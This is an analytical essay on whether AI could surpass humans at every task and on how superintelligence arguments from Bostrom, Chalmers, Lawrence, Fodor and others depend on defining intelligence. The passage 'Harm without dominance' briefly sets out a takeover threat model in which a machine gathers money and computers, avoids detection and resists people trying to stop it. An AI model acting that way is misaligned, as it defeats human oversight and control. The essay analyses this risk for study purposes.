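Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods perform equally on average over a finite set of problems if and only if the problems are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any problem's values among its locations always gives another problem in the set. A collection of real landscapes is not closed in this way. Neighbouring points on a hill have similar heights, so walking uphill is a sensible way to look for the summit. Shuffling the heights would produce isolated spikes unlike any landscape on Earth.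 Igel and Toussaint think that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form a closed set.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that the no free lunch theorem assumes data that can almost never be compressed much, whereas real datasets compress very well. A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore succeed at tasks that seem to have nothing in common.

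*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* gives a fair warning that knowing that real problems aren't all equally likely doesn't tell anyone which method to use, since a method has to fit the patterns that actually occur. This applies to brains as much as to computers, so the theorem doesn't imply that people must be better at any task. Goldfeder and colleagues rightly use it to reject definitions of general intelligence that cover everything computable. But by their own account, human abilities cover only a tiny part of what is computable, and nothing in the theorem prevents a machine from outperforming humans throughout that part.

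### Could anyone check?

Even if one machine were better than another at everything, there might be no way to prove it. Winchell points out that no general procedure can decide whether one computer beats another on every question when there are infinitely many questions and no limit on computation. His argument relies on Turing's result about the halting problem, that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

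A reliable way of telling whether one machine beats another on every question would also solve the halting problem. Suppose P is any program and the questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Machine A answers question *n* correctly unless P has stopped within *n* steps, in which case it answers wrongly. Machine B always answers wrongly. A then beats B on every question exactly when P never stops, so comparing the two machines would show whether P stops.

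Even when a comparison is undecidable, one machine may be ahead of the other, but no general method can determine this for every pair of machines. The difficulty disappears with a finite set of questions and a fixed computing budget for each, because a tester can run both machines until they answer or exhaust the budget. Winchell also considers the view, which he associates with John Lucas and Roger Penrose, that human minds can do more than any computer. If that were true, people could answer some questions that no computer could answer in full, so no computer could be better than people at everything. He mentions this view as one of two options and doesn't argue for it.

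### How long is the list?

A system can therefore outperform humans at every task only on a restricted list of tasks. That list can still include every job that anyone has ever been paid to do. But outperforming humans on the whole list gets harder as the list grows, and how much harder depends on how success at one task relates to success at another.

Suppose a machine has a 99% chance of being better than people at any given task. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of being better at every task is 0.99 raised to the number of tasks, which is about 37% for 100 tasks and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 tasks. To have a 50% chance of being better at all 1,000, the machine would need a 99.93% chance on each.

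Abilities are rarely independent, however, as the general factor in test results shows. At the opposite extreme, a single breakthrough decides everything, and the machine leads on all the tasks or on none. Its chance of leading everywhere then stays at 99% however long the list is. A case in between is more realistic. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a general method of learning works, which would give the machine a 99.99% chance on each task. If the method fails, its chance on each task is only about 90%. The average for a single task is still 99%, but the results for a long list are quite different:

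| How the tasks are related | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Mostly dependent on one method | 93% | 89% | 81% |
| Entirely dependent on one breakthrough | 99% | 99% | 99% |

So multiplying the separate chances for each task could make a forecast wrong by a factor of thousands. Bostrom's "virtually all" is much more likely to be true than "every". Even if the tasks are independent, the machine in this example has a better than 99% chance of leading on at least 980 of the 1,000.

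Dependence between tasks can also lower the machine's chance of leading on all of them. A design might always fall behind on exactly one of 100 tasks, without anyone knowing in advance which one. Its chance of leading on each task would again be 99%, but its chance of leading on all 100 would be zero. Something like this would happen if getting better at one thing always made a system worse at another, which is how Lawrence suspects intelligence works.

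### The embodiment factor

Lawrence's main example is the trade-off between thinking and communicating. In his 2017 paper, Lawrence defines an "embodiment factor" as an agent's computing power divided by the rate at which it can communicate. A high factor means that an agent can share only a tiny part of what it works out. His estimates for people differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much the brain computes:

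| | Operations per second | Bits communicated per second | Embodiment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 10 |
| Person, 2016 estimate | 10¹⁵ | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Person, 2017 estimate | 10¹⁸ | 100 | 10¹⁶ |

The larger figure comes from an estimate of what fully simulating the brain would require, which may be far more than the brain needs for thinking. With either figure, the gap between people and the desktop computer is enormous. Lawrence compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle tyres and the computer to a go-kart, whose small engine can put all its power on the track.

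People can't copy their thoughts into one another's heads, so each has to keep a private model of everyone else. Someone following a hesitant car may work out that the driver is looking for a parking space, or is new to driving, from very little evidence and a good deal of self-knowledge. A man who makes his partner a hot drink instead of speaking relies on the same skill. Lawrence suggests that much of human culture, and perhaps even consciousness, comes from having to make the most of this limited ability to communicate. Two computers don't need to model each other this way, because one can send the other its data.

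This is why Lawrence suspects that a machine may not be able to combine human emotional intelligence with fast communication. In 2016 he described this as a possible Pareto front, a set of options where an agent can't improve in one respect without getting worse in another. Such a trade-off might make it impossible to dominate human intelligence. He added that settling this would take more precise definitions.

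A trade-off of this kind doesn't by itself stop a machine from outperforming people at both skills. Suppose people can score 8 for planning and 4 for improvising, or 6 and 6, or 4 and 8, but nothing better. A machine with its own trade-off might reach 12 and 9, or 10 and 10, or 9 and 12. It can't plan better without improvising worse, but each of its options beats every human option at both skills. Lawrence's conclusion would follow only if people were already at the limit for all physically possible minds. He gives no reason to believe they are, and his own view that evolution puts robustness before efficiency suggests they aren't.

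One reply to the example is that people are limited to a slow channel, while a machine with a fast one can also use it slowly. Pausing between words wouldn't by itself give a machine insight into other minds, but if social skill comes from practice under a tight limit, developers could train a system, or part of one, under that limit and leave the rest fast. Lawrence's 2016 wording allows for this, since he said only that imitating our emotional intelligence might require building in the limited communication too. The machine would then be at a disadvantage only in tasks that require both fast and slow communication at once, and it is hard to think of many.

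Lawrence's figure of 10 for a computer also describes a desktop machine on a fast network. A language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 140 billion operations for each word or word fragment it writes. If each carries ten bits of information, that is about 14 billion operations per bit. By this rough calculation, a model that communicates through text has an embodiment factor more than a billion times that of Lawrence's desktop, though still well below his estimates for people.

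A high embodiment factor doesn't measure ability either. In *The Atomic Human*, Lawrence puts ordinary human communication at 2,000 bits a minute, and that of Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French editor who dictated a book by blinking one eye after a stroke, at six. Bauby's embodiment factor was over 300 times that of other people, but the stroke hadn't made him 300 times better at understanding them. Lawrence must mean that living with a narrow communication channel shapes a mind over a long time. This is a plausible account of how our social intelligence developed, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to get it.

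Lawrence's 2017 paper describes another way, in which a machine with enough data doesn't need an inner model of people because "with sufficient data we also turn out to be very predictable". He considers such predictions brittle, since they fail in unfamiliar circumstances and leave out much of what people base their decisions on. If he is right, people keep an advantage in new situations with few clues. This needs testing, as the embodiment factor can't settle it.

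### An artificial general vehicle

In John Koetsier's podcast interview *AGI*, Lawrence also uses a comparison that doesn't depend on estimates of the brain. He asks what an "artificial general vehicle" would look like. It might be a bicycle, a pickup truck or the SR-71, a spy plane built to outrun missiles. He says the question is absurd until someone explains what the vehicle is for. A bicycle is useless for spying on the Soviet Union, but it may be the best way to get to work for someone who wants to stay healthy. A vehicle that carries more is heavier and so slower, which means no single design can be best at everything. He thinks people who hope to combine every ability in one machine are imagining Chitty Chitty Bang Bang, the flying car of the children's film.

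Lawrence's vehicle comparison works well against the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, like height, but the claim that a system could outperform humans in every capability doesn't depend on that idea. A company that owns a bicycle, a truck and a plane can do all three of Lawrence's jobs, although no single vehicle can do them all. Similarly, a system that contains many specialists and picks the right one for each task can match them all, apart from any performance lost in choosing.

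That cost is not always small. Suppose a person scores 80 on each of a range of tasks. The system's specialists score 95 on the tasks they suit and 20 on the others, and choosing a specialist takes time worth 2 points. If the system chooses correctly with probability *q*, its expected score is

95*q* + 20(1 − *q*) − 2.

This exceeds 80 only if *q* is more than about 83%. A system with excellent specialists but a poor way of choosing between them would score lower than a person who is merely good at everything.

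A truck with a bicycle and a plane on board has to carry their weight on every trip, while an unused program takes up some storage but adds almost nothing to the computation needed to run another program. Goldfeder and colleagues, who want AI to specialise, accept that one system can combine specialised parts. They expect a system that both predicts protein folding and folds laundry to perform worse than a specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a dedicated part of itself. They mention language models that already work like this, using only some of their parameters for each input. Training one network on many tasks can improve its performance if the tasks have a common structure, but can worsen it if they compete for the same capacity. Keeping specialists separate avoids this competition but loses some of the benefit of training on related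 tasks.

The remaining part of Lawrence's comparison concerns jobs that need opposite qualities at once. A fleet with a fast plane and a large truck still can't move 20 tonnes at three times the speed of sound. Lawrence's own example is planning and improvising. Someone who prepares a task in detail does better if it goes as expected, and someone who improvises does better if it doesn't. Each has to choose an approach before knowing how the task will go, and Lawrence says that "you don't get to have both".

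For many tasks, software doesn't have to choose between two approaches, because two copies of a program can each try one and the better result can be kept. This doesn't work in a negotiation or an emergency landing, where there is only one attempt, but a person in that situation has to choose under the same uncertainty. If 100 people approach the landing in 100 different ways, one of them will probably have chosen exactly the right plan, and the machine may do worse than that person. It can still be a better pilot than any of them over 1,000 landings, and a claim of superiority in every capability is about performance over many attempts.

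### How far ahead can anyone see?

Some limits come from the world and apply to every agent, human or machine. Lawrence argued in 2016 that intelligence must level off because prediction does. Nobody can simulate the whole world, so every forecaster uses a simplified model, and its errors grow as it predicts further ahead. Beyond some point, he said, the uncertainty is so large that more computing power makes no difference.

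An invented example shows how severe this is. Suppose a weather forecast is useful until its error reaches 32 times its starting value, and the error doubles every two days. The forecast is then useful for ten days. To get to 20 days, the forecaster has to make the starting error 32 times smaller, and to get to 30 days, 32 times smaller again. In general,

useful days = doubling time × log₂(largest useful error / starting error).

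Because of the logarithm, huge improvements in measurement and computing produce only modest extensions, for machines and people alike.

A limit on how far ahead anyone can predict doesn't limit how much better one agent's results can be than another's. Suppose one ship's captain can foresee storms three days ahead and another five. If the nearest harbour is four days away, only the second will reach it in time. Lawrence himself agreed with Bostrom that intelligence would probably level off far above ours, but he didn't expect the results to be beyond our imagination. He pointed out that machines were already far better than people at predicting the weather, and that we can easily imagine this.

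No system can outperform people at tasks where prediction is completely impossible, such as calling a fair coin toss, because intelligence doesn't help. A machine therefore can't be better than humans at literally every task. It could still dominate them, since dominance allows ties, and few people would find these ties reassuring if the machine were superior at other tasks.

### The perpetual motion comparison

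Lawrence makes a much stronger claim when he compares superintelligence with perpetual motion. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, from November 2025, he called the two promises equally silly and imagined the car makers of 1925 investing fortunes in a car that needs no fuel. A footnote limits the comparison to a "superintelligence singularity", a process in which an AI keeps improving its own ability to improve itself. He admitted that the theory behind the comparison was still far from complete and probably contained mistakes.

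Lawrence (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument in a March 2026 talk, *Information, Energy and Intelligence*. He argues that any intelligent system must acquire information, store it, process it, erase some of it to make room, and act on the result. Each step uses physical resources, and Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. He concludes that unbounded intelligence would violate physical principles, just as perpetual motion does.

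One of the limits he cites concerns learning. Suppose someone wants to estimate how often a possibly biased coin lands heads. If the coin is nearly fair, the typical error of an estimate that is right on average can't be less than about 5 percentage points after 100 tosses, or about half a point after 10,000. Statisticians can prove this from the amount of information in the tosses. The limit is the same for any person or machine, and only more tosses can lower it.

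These limits exclude unbounded intelligence. But, as with Landauer's limit alone, they would rule out a machine much better than people only if people were already close to those limits.

Lawrence's own figures suggest that both brains and computers are very far from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. He takes a low estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain and assumes that each operation erases one bit. At the limit, a year of this computation would need about 100 joules. The brain uses about 600 million joules a year, several million times as much. With the higher estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second, it would still use several thousand times the minimum. He puts today's computers billions of times above the limit, so they have even more room to improve.

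Human bandwidth is also evidently far below what physics allows. Lawrence tells Koetsier that computers communicate about 300 million times faster than people, roughly the ratio of the speed of light to walking pace. Physical limits on energy and bandwidth therefore wouldn't prevent a superintelligence, but this doesn't prove that anyone can build one, since a system may fail for other reasons.

Lawrence makes the best counterargument himself when he says that engines changed the world despite the laws of thermodynamics. The cars of 1925 needed fuel and obeyed those laws, and they could still outrun any human. His slides of October 2026 again apply the comparison to promises of a "superintelligence singularity". There it is a fair criticism of anyone who expects self-improvement to continue forever. But a process that stopped at a physical limit could still pass the human level long before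 reaching it.

### What nobody can learn from the data

A lack of information can limit a system more than a lack of energy. Dominitz and Manski study what econometricians call identification problems, which are questions that more data of the same kind cannot settle. In their example, an election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded.

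In round numbers, a pollster who contacts 10,000 people gets 130 answers, and 71 of them are for Trump. His share among all 10,000 is 0.7% (71 people) if none of the 9,870 who didn't answer support him, and 99.4% (9,941 people) if they all do. Without further assumptions, the poll shows only that the true figure lies between these two. Contacting a million people would produce 13,000 answers but leave the same range, because the share of people who didn't answer would be the same.

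Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who didn't answer resemble those who did, at least within groups of the same age, sex and so on. Dominitz and Manski don't find this credible, since willingness to answer may be related to political preference. They recommend weaker assumptions. If the pollster assumes only that support for Trump among people who didn't answer is within 5 points of support among those who did, Trump's share must be between about 49% and 59%. This range depends mostly on the assumption, and the poll data can't be used to check whether 5 points is right.

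Medicine has a version of the problem that no survey can solve, because nobody can observe what drug B would have done for a patient who took drug A instead. Randomized trials let researchers compare average outcomes, but in most trials some patients drop out or don't take the drug they were given. Climate scientists have only one history of the Earth's climate to use in choosing between competing models.

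Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI based on current machine learning will do better than people at finding credible assumptions about missing data. The published methods they reviewed mostly fill the gaps with artificial values and assume that data are missing at random, and machine-learning researchers pay more attention to the quantity of data than to its quality. Dominitz and Manski also warn that people may trust the results too much. But they don't rule out that a different kind of AI will one day find an approach that no human can currently imagine.

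Dominitz and Manski's argument about the limit on what the data reveal is much more secure than their doubt about current AI. The limit is a matter of arithmetic, so a superintelligence with the same poll and no other information would only tie with a student, since both would get the same range. The doubt about current AI rests on a review of published methods rather than a contest between AI systems and econometricians. A system that can follow the calculation above can also report the full range, however its developers trained it. It might also follow the advice Dominitz and Manski give to people and get a different kind of data, for example by going back to some of those who didn't answer.

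People and machines can also differ in how they handle the uncertainty that remains. Dominitz and Manski begin by removing dominated actions, but after that there is usually no single right answer. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson: "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". If a person prepares for the worst case and a machine maximises the average result, both may be acting reasonably, and either may get the better result.

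A tester can sometimes find out who had the better judgement by waiting. An election result shows how far off each forecaster was, and after many elections a consistent difference in skill would be visible. But if a patient took drug A, and a doctor and a machine disagree about what drug B would have done for that patient, one of them may well have judged better, but no later event will show which, so no comparison can record it.

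## Does the case about superintelligence need a definition of intelligence?

In Bostrom's warning about superintelligence, machines come to exceed people in intelligence, they improve themselves quickly, and one of them gains control of the world and uses it for purposes nobody wanted. Critics object that "intelligence" changes meaning between these steps, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Defenders reply that they can make the case with a rough definition, or without the word.

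### Lathes that make better lathes

In 2016 Lawrence made the objection with a comparison from engineering. Machine tools can make the parts of other machine tools, and have long done so more precisely than anyone could by hand. Lawrence calls this a technological singularity, because the tools surpassed human ability by improving on themselves. People had no reason to fear it, and it had a limit, since no machine can cut metal with infinite precision.

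Engineers can follow such a process because they measure precision by tolerance, the largest error they allow in a finished part. Suppose a craftsman can file a pin to within 0.1 millimetres of the right width, and three generations of lathes cut it to within 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 millimetres. The last lathe is 100 times as precise as the craftsman, and "precise" means the same thing throughout. A very precise lathe may still be slow or expensive, and no engineer would infer otherwise from its tolerance. If the makers said only that each lathe was "better" than the last, a buyer might well assume that it was faster too.

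Lawrence thinks Bostrom makes this kind of mistake by combining different facets of intelligence into worst cases. His example is the "savant idiot", a machine that outdoes us in every way but pursues one simple goal to absurd lengths. Lawrence says that even the simplest person balances conflicting goals, so a machine that couldn't do this would be worse than people at something important and wouldn't be superintelligent.

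### Three meanings in one book

James Fodor, another critic of Bostrom's 2014 book, finds three meanings of intelligence in it. The first is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. The second is a single quantity, rather like IQ. The third is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Fodor then estimates how likely the main steps of Bostrom's argument are under each meaning:

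| Step | All human abilities | One quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid rise far above human level | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six "superpowers" | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

Bostrom's superpowers are abilities that could give a machine control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Fodor admits that his estimates are subjective, but no column shows every step as likely.

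The first row contains the clearest failure. Like Good in 1965, Bostrom starts with a machine that is better than people at cognitive tasks in general. Designing AI is one of these tasks, so the machine can design AI better than we can. Up to this point, intelligence is a list of abilities. The machine then uses its skill to raise its intelligence, which makes it a better designer, so it can raise its intelligence faster still. Now intelligence is a quantity, and Bostrom gives an equation for its growth:

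rate of change in intelligence = design effort / difficulty of further improvement.

If the machine does the design work itself, its effort is proportional to its intelligence, and the difficulty of improving it stays constant, then its intelligence grows exponentially. But a list of abilities has no single rate of growth. Suppose the machine rewrites part of itself and becomes 20% faster at proving theorems, while its skill at designing AI stays the same. It has improved, but there is no reason to expect the next improvement any sooner.

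One of Fodor's readers replied that a machine could improve in several respects at once. That is possible, but Fodor is right that it weakens the argument, because someone then has to show that the different abilities would improve together.

His objection about goals is less convincing. He thinks a machine with all human abilities would be very unlikely to keep an absurd goal, because it could ponder moral dilemmas and examine its own desires. But people can examine a desire and keep it, and some with a deep knowledge of literature and philosophy have pursued terrible ends. This step can therefore use the broad meaning of intelligence throughout. The same reply weakens Lawrence's example, because a machine with one strange goal could still greatly exceed us in virtually all domains.

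### Is a rough definition enough?

In a 2013 essay for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser defends the use of imprecise definitions at an early stage. Mathematicians worked with numbers for thousands of years before they had the modern definition, and with the square root of −1 long before they could explain what it meant. His main example is the term "self-driving car", which people have used loosely since the 1930s. It could have covered a car that followed a buried cable, a modified 1955 Studebaker that braked for obstacles but could make only preprogrammed turns, or Navlab, which drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States in 1995. Engineers made progress without deciding which of these counted as self-driving.

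They could do so because they had exact measures of other things, such as accident rates, speed and the share of a journey completed without human help. Muehlhauser's example is a good answer to anyone who would postpone all discussion of advanced AI until there is a perfect definition. It doesn't answer Fodor, because a vague term can guide research and still invalidate an inference. Someone who heard that Navlab was "self-driving" and concluded that the driver could sleep would have been badly wrong, since it needed human help for 1.8% of a 3,000-mile journey, or 54 miles.

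The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a position close to Muehlhauser's. He can't give necessary and sufficient conditions for superintelligence, but there are things an AI could do that would convince him it was superintelligent. The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that the concept is coherent. He accepts *g*, the general factor in human test scores, as a meaningful variable, but compares it to horsepower, which doesn't explain how a car moves. His opponents can also use this comparison, because a buyer can rank two engines by horsepower without knowing how either works. But they have no unit like horsepower that applies to both people and machines, and *g* can't serve as one because it describes only how people differ.

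Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, are less patient with requests for a definition. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from the book's online supplement, they point out that a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. They also note that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees none, so the word "intelligence" refers to something real even if nobody can define it. They are right that a machine could harm us without fitting anyone's definition. But people in a burning forest can see the fire, while the harm from superintelligence is a prediction, and anyone who makes it has to give reasons to expect machines to have particular abilities.

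### An explosion of something else

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) had already stated the argument without using the concept of intelligence. He uses two capacities, G and H. A system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. H is a capacity we care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific kind of reasoning. If people can create a system with more G than they have, both capacities will rise far above the human level, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

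To make this exact, Chalmers writes G(x) for the amount of G that system x has, and G′(x) for the most that x can give to a system it creates. He assumes two things:

- people can create a system with more G than their own, so G′(people) > G(people);
- whenever G rises by some factor from one system to another, G′ rises by at least the same factor.

Let δ be the factor by which the first machine exceeds its human makers. The second assumption implies that this machine can create a successor at least δ times better than itself, and that each successor can do the same. After *n* generations, G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If the desired level of H requires a thousandfold increase in G, reaching it takes 73 generations.

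This repairs the inference that Fodor attacks. G means the same thing at every step, and the move from one ability to others becomes a separate assumption that researchers can test. Chalmers calls the strength of these connections "a substantive open question", and expects a stronger link with the capacity to do science than with the capacity to be happy. The link can also be indirect, since a machine that programs very well but negotiates poorly might be able to build a good negotiator. The common factor in language models' test scores is weak evidence for such links, and the pattern could change in machines that redesign themselves.

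The assumption that G amplifies itself is harder to establish. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its makers, the next is 5% better than the first, and the gains keep halving. Every machine builds a better successor, yet none exceeds the original makers by more than about 21%. So showing that each machine can build a better one isn't enough to establish the assumption. Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability can have large effects, as when Turing contributed to the computer and the average person contributed nothing. That is a reason to expect some large advances, but it doesn't show that one advance would make the next equally large.

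### Davis and Bensinger

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) criticised Bostrom for treating intelligence as a single quantity with almost no upper limit. He expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thought the prediction that intelligence would rise rapidly depended on it. Memory and processing speed can be measured, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence across species or among people.

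Davis also denied that more intelligence must bring more power. Elephants have far larger brains than mice without a comparable advantage in power, and he asked why a supercomputer should compare to us as we compare to mice, rather than as elephants compare to mice. He was not impressed by speed either, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can still do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long.

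Rob Bensinger answered Davis in February 2015, in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. Bensinger found Chalmers's version of the case more plausible than Bostrom's and agreed that the case did not depend on measuring intelligence along a single dimension. Bostrom had suggested representing abilities as a surface in many dimensions, and had offered his equations only as illustrations. He had also written that we could infer nothing about what an AI could do from an IQ of 6,455, since it might be good at IQ questions and little else.

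Bensinger replaced the general question about intelligence with five others:

- Will the first superintelligent AI come from systems that improve themselves?
- How much of their progress will come from an ability, such as programming, that helps to improve itself?
- Will the gains speed up, or will they repeatedly stall?
- Will other important abilities improve as well?
- How long will all this take?

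These are better questions, although the first still contains the word "superintelligent" and so needs a list of abilities. But they don't refute Davis, who argued that the prediction of a *fast* rise loses much of its support without a single dimension of intelligence. He never claimed that Bostrom believed in one. The five questions show what evidence could restore that support, but Bensinger didn't have it in 2015.

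Bensinger has the stronger argument about speed. He imagines AI scientists whose only advantage is that they think a million times faster than people, so they could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. Slower thinkers could be harmed before they reach the same results. If an attacker can exploit a flaw in a bank's software within a day and the bank needs ten days to repair it, the repair may come too late.

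He also concedes that some research can't go faster than its equipment allows. Suppose a project takes a year of thought and a year of experiments. Making thought a million times faster reduces the first year to about half a minute, but the experiments still take a year, so the project is only twice as fast.

Bensinger and Davis's disagreement about power is partly about words. Bensinger uses "intelligence" for power that doesn't depend on physical strength or particular surroundings. By that definition, more intelligence always means more power of this kind. Davis's doubt is then about whether a larger or faster machine would be more intelligent. The elephant is a reason to take that doubt seriously, but it is weak evidence about machines, because engineers can make changes that evolution never could.

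### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares choose one meaning of intelligence and try to keep to it. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they define intelligence by the work it does, as people define engines. A rocket motor and a hamster wheel have little in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the work of intelligence is prediction, which means anticipating what will happen, and steering, which means bringing about a chosen outcome. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers the game towards checkmate.

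They consider prediction fairly objective to measure, but a careless scoring rule would reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance of rain and gets a score equal to the probability given to whatever happens. An honest forecast then earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a false claim of certainty earns 0.8. The remedy is to use a logarithm:

score = log₂(probability given to what happened).

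Scores are now zero or negative, and higher is better. The honest forecast averages −0.72, which is better than the −1.34 average for a claim of 99%. The logarithm also makes the scores for the parts add up to the score for the whole, so the total is the same whether a tester asks about rain and wind in one question or two.

This rule is exact for a given set of questions, but someone still has to choose the set, and a forecaster who is better at predicting the weather may be worse at predicting elections.

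Steering is also harder to judge because agents can aim at different things. If Alice ends up with pineapple on her pizza, we can't tell whether she steered well until we know whether she likes pineapple. Two generals may be equally skilled and want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that better training makes an AI's predictions more accurate but doesn't automatically make it aim at what people want. This supports Bostrom's claim about strange goals better than a claim about intelligence in general does, because it identifies steering as the part of intelligence that leaves the goal open. It doesn't show which goals an AI will have.

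Their book counts a machine as superintelligent if it is much better than any person at almost every problem of prediction and steering, except where there is little room to improve on human performance. Among tasks with little room for improvement, AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* distinguishes those that people already do almost perfectly from those that are too hard for anyone to do well. The exception is sensible, but it could protect the claim from any contrary evidence. If a machine predicts wars no better than historians do, defenders of the claim can always say that nobody could do better, so they would need separate evidence of the limit. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) concludes from research on human expertise that the limits to prediction are real but still leave AI room to improve substantially on people.

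*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a "linguistic sleight of hand" that puts their conclusion into the definition. This is partly right, because if intelligence includes bringing about chosen outcomes, a superintelligence is powerful by definition. But the definition doesn't settle whether anyone can build such a machine or what it would aim at, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue for those claims separately. It would be a mistake to call a machine superintelligent because it does well on tests, and then assume that it must also be good at bringing about chosen outcomes.

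### Harm without dominance

Much of the concern about advanced AI applies even to a machine that isn't better than people at everything. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarises an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that begins with AI systems that can outperform the best humans on "some set of tasks" that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research. A machine could meet this condition and still be bad at cooking and writing poetry.

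A single ability can be enough for serious harm. Suppose a program finds and exploits software flaws better than any human team but can do nothing else well. Someone could still use it to shut down the computers of a hundred hospitals and endanger their patients. Likewise, an unusually persuasive program could help a swindler or a political party without understanding physics.

Lawrence agrees that machines needn't exceed our intelligence to have large effects on society. In 2016 he was concerned about systems with enough personal data to anticipate what people would do, and he thought Bostrom's distant scenarios distracted from this. His criticism of superintelligence as a concept neither shows nor was meant to show that AI is harmless.

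A machine would need more than one ability to gain lasting control over humanity. It would have to obtain money and computers, avoid detection, and respond to people who tried to stop it, many of them with AI of their own. Breadth therefore matters again, but only across the abilities needed to take and keep control. Bostrom's six superpowers are an attempt to list those abilities, and he could have built his argument on them without a general definition of intelligence.

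AI developers use lists of this kind to decide which safeguards a model needs. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas separately: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has a "high" and a "critical" threshold. A model reaches the high threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model that crosses a threshold in one area needs safeguards for that area, even if it performs badly in the others.

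This avoids the need for weights, because strength in one area can't offset weakness in another. The company still has to choose which areas to include. The first version of the framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version left that risk to OpenAI's other policies. The thresholds also need good tests. "As much help as an engineer" is much clearer than "more intelligent than an engineer", but two evaluators could still disagree about whether a model had reached it.

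### Which claims need a common scale?

Some claims about superintelligence do require a measure of intelligence as a whole. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) disputes the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and a factor only makes sense on a scale with a true zero, such as weight. IQ and the Epoch Capabilities Index have no true zero. Thorstad instead objects that the hypothesis relies on implausible assumptions about growth. The lack of a scale would remain a problem even if those assumptions were reasonable.

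Comparisons of distance need a scale too, though not a true zero. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence might be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Checking this would require measuring both gaps in the same unit. The comparison shows that he means a very large difference, but nobody can calculate anything from it.

| Claim about a machine | What it requires |
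|---|---|
| It finds software flaws faster than the best human team | A set of programs, a team and a clock |
| It outdoes people in virtually all domains | A list of domains and a rule for counting them |
| It is as far above us as we are above mice | A scale on which gaps are comparable |
| It is a thousand times more intelligent than we are | A scale with a true zero |

Whether progress in machine intelligence seems to accelerate depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on a test. The gains get larger each time, so progress seems to accelerate. The base-2 logarithms of the same scores are about 6.6, 7.6, 8.6 and 9.6, which make progress look steady. Chalmers says that for any measure on which the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore asks for a measure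 that fits our intuitions about intelligence. But those intuitions come from people and animals, and are a poor guide to machines far more capable than either.

His version with G and H doesn't fully avoid this difficulty, since "proportionate" increases in G also depend on the scale. It works best when the capacity has a natural unit. For example, researchers could record how many months each generation of AI needs to design the next. If the times were 12, 6 and 3 months, the design work would be getting faster in any unit of time. But shorter intervals wouldn't show how much better each generation was. If each gain was also half the previous one, starting at 10%, new generations would arrive faster and faster, but their total improvement would stay below 22%.
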